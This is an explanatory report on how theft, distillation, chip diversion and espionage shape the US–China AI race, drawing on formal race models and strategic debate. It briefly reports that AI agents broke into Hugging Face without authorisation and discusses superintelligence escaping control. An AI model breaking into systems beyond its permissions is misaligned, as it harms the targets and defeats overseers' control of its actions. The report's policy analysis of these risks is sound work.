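# How security incidents affect US–China AI competition and the prospects for international limits on training

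## The kinds of incident, the possible responses and the state of the US–China contest

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and their governments compete to have the most capable systems, known as frontier models. US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai follow some months behind, and the US government restricts China's supply of advanced chips to preserve that lead. Security incidents can upset this contest. Here, a security incident means theft, copying, espionage, chip diversion or an unauthorised break-in by an AI agent, when governments or the public learn of it. A government may then do nothing, or it may tighten its trade restrictions, spend more on security, or seek an agreement with its rival on how far either side trains its models.

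As of early October 2026, the public knew of few thefts of frontier models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of incident, which differ in what the rival gains and how a government could sensibly respond.

### What a rival can take

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines a model's weights as the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. Customers of a closed model send their questions to the company's servers and never get access to the weights, whereas anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

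Training takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the US company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, a model from early 2025. Someone who copies a trained model's weights gets the result without needing the chips, electricity or failed experiments that went into it.

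The developer also loses control of the stolen copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. AISI was writing about models that companies release on purpose, but a developer would have just as little control over a stolen one, although only the thief would also have it. The stolen copy's value is still limited, because the file does not contain the methods for building a successor and becomes less valuable as newer models appear. Serving the model to millions of users would also take chips that China is short of.

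Distillation lets a rival copy some of a stronger model's abilities without breaking into the developer's servers or taking the weights. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global risks, a company puts millions of questions to the stronger model, records its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. The company has to repeat this whenever a better model appears, whereas a theft of weights is a single event.

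In an insider theft of trade secrets, an employee takes know-how such as training code, chip designs or experimental results. This helps a rival more with its next model than with its current one. The loss is hard to estimate because much of the same knowledge spreads legally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions espionage alongside published blog posts and ideas picked up at San Francisco house parties. An insider can also take model weights, so this category overlaps with weight theft.

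Chip diversion means buying AI chips legally, usually ones designed by the US company Nvidia, and moving them to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. Nothing is taken from an AI laboratory. With remote access, the chips stay where they are and a Chinese company rents their computing power from abroad. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it. US rules did not forbid the rental. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats smuggling, remote access and distillation as ways around the same shortage of compute. The Nvidia affair of November 2026, in which US intelligence reportedly believed that a woman close to the company's chief executive was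 a Chinese spy, falls somewhere between espionage and chip supply.

An AI agent is a program, built on a model, that carries out long tasks by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No foreign power was behind the break-in, and China gained nothing from it. A theft helps one country at its rival's expense, but both countries can learn from an agent break-in about a danger they share. Agent break-ins are therefore the most likely of these incidents to lead to talks.

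### Three responses, and how far a limit can bind

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence to do so. According to 80,000 Hours, the US and Dutch governments have since 2019 blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and since December 2024 US rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls by approving sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips.

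Security investment is what laboratories and governments spend on guarding model weights, vetting staff and catching customers who distil the models. A training limit is an agreed rule that caps, sets conditions on or pauses the training of frontier models.

Each response addresses some incidents better than others. Chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a file, but they restrict what a thief can do with it. Better security at a laboratory does not prevent smuggling. A training limit addresses a break-in by an AI agent fairly directly, but agreeing to one after a theft requires the victim to rely on the thief's word.

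Limits also vary in how much they demand. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest.

| Limit | What each side owes the other | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A warning when a serious AI incident occurs | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Notification | Advance word of a large training run or release | Secrecy about plans and timing |
| Shared testing | A chance to test models for dangerous abilities | Secrecy about what the models can do, perhaps a later release |
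| Compute cap | No training run above an agreed number of FLOP | Larger models, and privacy in its data centres |
| Pause | No frontier training until a set date or condition | All progress that depends on new training |

Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. Governments also test models together, but so far only as allies. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed a model from Moonshot AI. Joint testing by the US and China would be considerably more demanding for both. In the middle of the range of possible responses, ChinaTalk usefully distinguishes between holding finished models back for safety tests, which lets capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory, and restricting inputs such as compute, which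 slows that growth.

Which country a compute cap restrains depends on where the cap is set. If both countries accepted a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, it would at first restrain only American developers. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used more than three times that amount. It estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which could grow more than twentyfold before reaching the ceiling. Epoch rates both estimates as no better than likely.

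### How far behind China is

The size of the US lead affects each of these choices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

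There is also no agreed figure for the US lead. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, into a single scale. Applying it to models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. This estimate is probably not independent of Epoch AI's, because it matches one that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, drew from Epoch's index.

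AISI asked more narrowly how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Both open models it reported on were Chinese, so the result is also a US–China comparison for that one skill. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and looked for the earlier closed model with a similar success rate. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also compares open with closed models, but across general abilities. Its four-month gap is not a figure for China, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

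AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed US models had made in April 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggests that they had not yet done so. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did in about 20 cases. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months. A lagging model can still do damage. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the newer GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

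CAISI's own estimate of the gap is among the longer ones. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models, based on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks use unpublished problems, which guards against models having seen the answers in training. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows the gap widening, while the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, shows it roughly steady. The article suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

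At the other extreme, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports about 3 per cent. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. A percentage difference between such ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the leading model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. This is a fair measure of how pleasant the two models are to use, but a poor measure of what they can do at the limit of their ability.

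Estimates of the gap also vary with timing, because models arrive in jumps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's release, when the model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking. It had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Most recently, on 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for GLM 5.3 and a possible lag of up to nine. Six to eight months is a reasonable summary of the gap in general ability in late 2026, with a wider gap at the hardest hacking tasks. The theft of a frontier model would eliminate that lead, at least until the next release.

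The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch estimates, in figures summarised by Bogaart and colleagues, that 72 per cent of AI chips since 2022 have gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. 80,000 Hours puts the US advantage higher, at roughly sixteen to one, possibly because that ratio is for training compute, as Heffernan describes it. The gap in production is larger still. The Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei, China's main chip designer, between 62,000 and 160,000. China makes up part of the shortfall by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

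On compute alone, China should be further behind than it is. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold compute disadvantage should mean a lag of about 13 months, twice the observed lag. The estimate assumes, as ChinaTalk also does, that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so the lag grows with the number of doublings in the compute gap. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, each adding a little over three months. To halve the lag, China must make up for two doublings, which is equivalent to having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that distillation is also worth a fourfold increase in chips.

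The subtraction leaves six or seven months that compute does not explain, and distillation may not account for all of them. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because a follower also saves effort by adopting efficiency gains that US laboratories have already proven and by training on the same specialised data at a lower price. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that others have oversold the effect. In this view, answers from a frontier model are a useful start in training a model to reason but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, also credits Chinese talent and loopholes in the export controls. Ending distillation completely would probably set China back by less than the full six months.

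### Judging whether an incident caused a policy

Governments often pass technology rules, and in a year with many incidents, almost any rule will come shortly after one. Four questions help to determine whether an incident led to a rule or merely preceded it.

A measure that looks like a response to an incident may already have been drafted when the incident happened. The US ban on memory sales dates from December 2024, a month before the release of DeepSeek's R1, the cheap Chinese model that wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. The ban therefore wasn't a reaction to the alarm over R1, though it looks like one. An incident can still hurry a stalled proposal along or make it stricter, and the evidence for that should be a change in the proposal's timing or severity.

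How closely a policy response fits an incident helps show whether the incident motivated it. After a theft of model weights, requiring laboratories to guard their weights is a close fit. A new limit on chip sales fits loosely at best, which suggests that officials used the theft as an occasion to adopt a policy they already wanted.

One sign that an incident led to a rule is that the rule's sponsors cited it. This is the easiest sign to check but also the easiest to fake, because a recent scandal helps to sell any bill. It is a little more informative if the sponsors never mention the incident, since the case for a link is then weak unless secrecy kept them quiet.

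Looking only at incidents that came before a new rule makes too many of them look like causes, so they need to be compared with similar incidents that drew no response. If several smuggling cases draw no reaction and the next one is followed by new controls, some other change, such as an election or a breakdown in trade talks, may explain the difference. There are enough known cases of chip smuggling and distillation to make that comparison, but hardly any of stolen frontier model weights. Claims about how Washington or Beijing would react to such a theft therefore have to rest on analogy.

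## What formal models of technology races say about theft

Besides analogy, one can use formal models to study how rivals might react to a theft. In such a model, one makes assumptions about what the rivals want, what they know and what they can do, then calculates how careful each would be. Most of the models below were not designed to study theft, but one can represent a theft by changing the numbers it would affect. A theft narrows the leader's lead, shows the rivals where each of them stands, and makes research less worth paying for, because a rival may take the results. These effects do not all change the rivals' caution in the same direction.

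In most of these models, the rivals choose only how careful to be. They cannot tighten export controls or sign a treaty, so the models cannot predict which policy a government would adopt. The models can still help determine whether a theft makes each side more willing to cut corners.

### How a smaller lead makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

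A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its own AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever

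s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is the most care it can take without the follower overtaking it, and taking less would add to the risk of disaster for no benefit.

Now suppose that a theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
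| 1 | 0.6 before the theft | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 after the theft | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 before the theft | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 after the theft | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With enmity at 1, the follower gains nothing if the leader wins. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.6 after the theft, the follower would therefore set its own just under 0.5, which would win it the race with nearly even odds of success. The leader can foresee this, so it drops its safety level to 0.1.

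The jump in risk is larger at the lower level of enmity. When enmity is lower, the leader can be completely safe with a lead of only 0.5, so a theft that cut its lead from 0.6 to 0.5 would not make it less safe. Below 0.5, each loss of 0.1 from the lead reduces safety by 0.2. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing model weights could also eliminate a substantial part of a developer's lead.

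A theft is also likely to make the rivals more hostile. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that applies race models to spying, argues that spies tend to shrink the lead and raise enmity. In its example, the discovery of a spy raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. If the lead stays at 0.6, the probability of disaster rises from 0 to 0.4, so even a failed theft can be dangerous once the victim discovers it. If the lead also falls to 0.1, the probability reaches 0.9.

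These probabilities are not forecasts for the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues measure capability in units of the progress a team would give up by taking full precautions, so a team with a lead of 0.6 could take 60 per cent of those precautions without falling behind. They give no way to convert these units into months, so the American lead of six to eight months cannot be entered into the formula.

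### What a theft reveals

The derivation above assumes public information, meaning that each team knows both teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and no information, where it knows neither. They conclude that more information generally makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero with no information, 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information.

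A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. A team that can also see its rival's capability cuts corners whenever the race is close, however strong both teams are. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9. If a spying scandal then reveals both capabilities without changing them, the team lowers its safety level to 0.1.

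This result depends on the model's other parameters. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.4, cutting corners matters more than skill, and the risk is higher with private information (82 per cent) than with public information (73 per cent).

How careful teams are also depends on how much luck there is in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model the chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is the difference between the two scores and m is called decisiveness. A team ahead by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 73 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the Δ/e rule applies again. When m is low, cutting corners raises the chance of winning only slightly, so both sides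 are more careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of m = 6. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure which research will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, the same leak could make a race safer in its early years but more dangerous later.

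They also give a historical case in which secrecy did harm. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the estimate was wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better intelligence might have prevented the rush. But the model is about safety, and the case is clearer evidence of a needless build-up than of anyone neglecting safety.

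One reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raised a similar objection to the essay's case against spies. Without spying, a leader cannot know that it leads, so it is prudent to assume that the rival is at least level. A government that assumes this will spend as little on safety as it can, even if it has the large lead that was supposed to make room for precautions.

A real theft also informs the two sides unequally. The thief learns at once how advanced the victim is, while the victim may learn only that someone broke in, and much later. None of the three information conditions describes this. When a government makes an accusation and describes what was taken, the situation is closest to public information, so publicity could have its own effect on the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future research a model in which states decide whether to spy.

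### When a closer race is safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the lesson of the shrinking lead reverses under some conditions. They model a race over many periods in which each side's technical knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In each period, a side either deploys some version of the technology or waits until it knows more. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A side runs less risk if it deploys a version below its level of knowledge, because it understands that version better. Both sides would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

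In one numerical example, a side that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Deploying a version one level below that reduces the chance to 1 per cent. A laggard on the lowest level has no safer version, so it must either accept the 11 per cent risk or wait. If enmity is high and the weaker technology has a fair chance of winning, the laggard deploys. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance with a 1 per cent risk. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.

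Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the side that is behind in a race takes more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and people playing a game risk far less than governments do. It suggests that a theft could make the thief more careful by helping it catch up, although a victim who fears being overtaken might become less careful.

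Whether a thief gains that kind of safety depends on what it steals. In the model, a laggard that catches up gains power and understanding together. Stolen weights give a thief the AI system's power but little of what its developer learned by building and testing it. Stafford and colleagues' model excludes this case because it assumes that no one can deploy technology beyond their own level of knowledge. By the model's logic, such a thief's risk in the example should be at least 11 per cent. The reassuring result applies better to an insider who takes research methods, especially if they include methods for making the AI system safe.

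Stafford and colleagues also consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. They expect hostile rivals to take fewer risks when evenly matched than when one is behind. But leaks would turn laggards too weak to compete into capable rivals, and a side with a temporary advantage would have reason to use it before its secrets leaked. They offer these points as questions for further study and do not derive them from the model.

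The model also helps to distinguish the effects of thefts from those of break-ins by AI agents. With enmity at 0.3, both sides deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster on each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent the laggard can hold back, and above that the leader can wait as well. Unlike the model's players, real governments don't know these risks exactly, so a break-in by an agent could convince both that the risk is higher than they had thought, and that might be enough to make them wait. With enmity at 0.6, the risk has to be higher before they wait, so a theft that worsened relations could offset the effect of the break-in.

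### Research that a rival can steal

The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu fix capability in advance and leave out the decision about how much research to fund. In practice, fear of theft affects that decision too. Suppose a project would widen a laboratory's lead by 0.2, but a rival has an even chance of stealing the result and cancelling the gain. The project then adds only 0.1 to the expected lead, so the laboratory should be willing to pay about half as much for it.

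In economics, spillovers are benefits that others receive without paying. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has an optional setting for them, called the R&D wedge, that scales down the return on research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and high initial costs probably leave the world with too little exploratory safety research. Neither paper is about espionage, and theft would not affect all research equally. A laboratory loses when a rival steals a way to make models more capable, but it may gain when a rival steals a way to make them safer, because a disaster would harm both. Fear of theft should therefore discourage capability research more than safety research, which would slow the race. But the laboratory could also respond by spending more on security, or by rushing to use each discovery before anyone copies it.

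*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to including theft in a model of two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader by any route, from published papers to espionage. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there would be less and less left to copy.

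Gan also gives a simpler formula, in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed:

months to catch up = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's own progress per month. A lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months imply that δG/a is about 3.9. If a single theft halves G, the catch-up time falls by only a third, from 12 months to about eight, because much of what the thief took would have leaked anyway. Losing the second half would eliminate the remaining eight months, so the last part of a lead is worth the most protection.

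The same model allows a rough comparison between securing the laboratories and restricting chips. Gan represents better research security as a cut in diffusion, and hardware restrictions as a cut in the follower's own progress. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points, of which 6.9 come from the leader using the extra time for a longer pause. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months and lowers the probability by about five points.

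Those cuts differ in size, so they do not show that security works better. When Gan compares equal cuts of 10 per cent, each adds about 0.6 months. A government choosing between them would need to know what each costs, which Gan leaves out. The reductions in risk also depend on a scenario that assumes unrestrained development by the leader alone has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A reader who thinks that figure is far too high has reason to discount the benefits.

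Perfect secrecy is not necessarily safe either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a US project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace if their espionage works, but if it fails, they may turn to military force because they see no way to catch up. The race models above leave out the option of military force.

Theft also weakens one possible basis for a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact can hold depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to give up technology in exchange for them, so good security may be necessary for this kind of agreement as well as an alternative to it.

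These newer models still don't treat espionage as a choice governments make. In Gan's model, diffusion continues at a set rate, and the follower cannot spend more on spies when it falls further behind. A model with that choice would also have to let the leader respond by spending more on security. Without such a model, there is no formal answer to whether better defences deter thieves or only make them try harder.

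### The assumptions behind the results

The most important assumption is that safety slows a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. If it took off k units instead, the same derivation would give the leader a safety level of Δ/(k × e). After the theft in the example, with a lead (Δ) of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 1, the probability of disaster is 0.9 when k is 1 and 0.5 when k is 0.2. It is zero when k is 0.1, so the theft then does no harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same assumption explicit. In its model, countries that care about being ahead of each other reduce safety to the minimum if making AI safe slows the growth of its capabilities. Laboratories that found ways to make AI safe with less loss of speed would therefore also make theft less dangerous.

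Another assumption is that there is only one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. This fits a theft of weights badly, because afterwards two parties can run the same AI model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's precautions count. When these count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability, each side takes only 55 per cent as much care as before, unless it had been completely safe to begin with. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

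The danger grows further if the stolen model reaches a third competitor. In Armstrong's model, going from two teams to three raises the average risk from 67 to 75 per cent when information is public, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

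The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish a breach later. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds, and a developer that neglects safety may be found out and earn nothing from its product. The risk of exposure can discourage developers from neglecting safety, which is impossible in a race with a single decision.

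In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and the danger grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Firms that are level can race or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Pacing together is better for both if the risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which profits grow when both race. For example, if profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, the threshold is a risk of about 5 per cent a year.

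Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. When firms pace, the one behind races until it draws level, and then both pause if their AI is not too far ahead of safety. A theft that closed the gap could bring that pause forward. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, two level teams take no precautions at all. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or pace also depends on what each expects of the other, and a theft gives the victim little reason to expect restraint.

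Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about information. If firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Spying that exposed hidden progress could therefore help sustain an agreement. Inspections could do the same with less hostility, if the two governments can check each other's laboratories without revealing the research inside.

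## Three strategic readings of a theft: race harder, secure the laboratories, or make a deal

Writers on strategy disagree about which policy to choose, a question the race models don't settle. If Washington learned that Chinese spies had copied the weights of the best American model, some of these writers would advise it to speed up and cut off more of China's chip supply, some to secure the laboratories before doing anything else, and others to seek a deal with Beijing. Most of them have in mind a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their advice is much less convincing to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would let its owner dominate everyone else.

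### Race harder

The case for speeding up starts from the small US lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". It adds that the White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race". In 2024 a US commission on economic and security relations with China had gone further, urging a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

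Neither statement was about a theft, but a theft fits the argument easily. The argument's first premise is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. A theft appears to prove that China wants this advantage, and it leaves the United States less time to get there first. If it is also true that China would continue when the United States slowed down, the United States must go faster. It must also deny China chips, because China would need them to run the stolen model.

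Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the worst case in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In this scenario, thieves take a model that can do AI research on its own, just before such models begin to speed up their own development. China then uses it to start the same acceleration without taking precautions, which forces the United States to hurry too. Aschenbrenner presents this "existential race" as a reason to prevent the theft, but he thinks the United States would have little choice but to race if the theft happened.

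Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who oppose racing, illustrate the logic of racing with numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and, if it holds back, a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build. A theft raises both risks, because it makes a Chinese system more likely and the hurry that follows makes an American system more dangerous. If both risks rose to 30 per cent, racing would have no advantage.

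A theft is also weaker evidence of China's intentions than it seems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies spy on their rivals' technology even when little is at stake, because that is their job. If China would steal frontier weights whether or not it was seeking dominance, Washington can infer little about its aims from the theft.

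The more serious problem is that China keeps up partly through distillation and American chips. If the United States speeds up without closing those channels, China will have more to copy, and both may go faster with the gap unchanged. Denying China chips is therefore the more defensible half of the programme, but people who stress the race have not consistently supported it. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called China "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. His position suits his company, as 80,000 Hours notes, but it also shows that people who believe in a race can disagree about whether to sell China chips.

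Racing may also help create the threat it is meant to counter. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by describing AI as a matter of national survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more concretely that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### Secure the laboratories first

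A lead is valuable partly because the leader can use the time to be careful, and Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on this idea. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, and that one to two months would leave none. But theft can erase a lead. If a laboratory stops for six months to test a model and spies copy it in the first week, the rival has the rest of the six months to develop it further. On this view, governments that want to slow down should secure the laboratories first.

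In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not do much for China, and that research secrets already mattered more. He estimated that the secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, while export controls perhaps tripled what Chinese laboratories paid for compute. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap in late 2026 is six to eight months, which is what one would expect if the secrets had leaked, but distillation, published research and Chinese talent could also explain it.

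To keep out a determined state, the laboratories would have to change how they work. Aschenbrenner lists data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances working in sealed rooms, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that companies may be unable to prevent such thefts without government help. War on the Rocks (2025) similarly argues against relying on companies' own incentives and export controls to keep the Chinese government from getting the most powerful systems.

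The usual objection to tighter security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that the country is better off keeping its lead while moving at 90 per cent of full speed than losing all of it to thieves. A rough calculation supports him. A 10 per cent slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, perfect security is worth that delay when the yearly chance of such a theft is above 17 per cent. However, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, another forum post, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow research a lot, including research on safety. If it halved the pace, the loss would be six months a year, and the chance of theft would have to be above 86 per cent. The post also argues that weaker security is worth having even if the best hackers can get past it.

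Another objection is that strong security could make conflict more likely. A laboratory that spies cannot enter can race in secret, leaving its rival to guess what is happening inside. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival that cannot steal may attack instead. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war once it had lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers mutual deterrence to an American race should not pursue the highest level of security.

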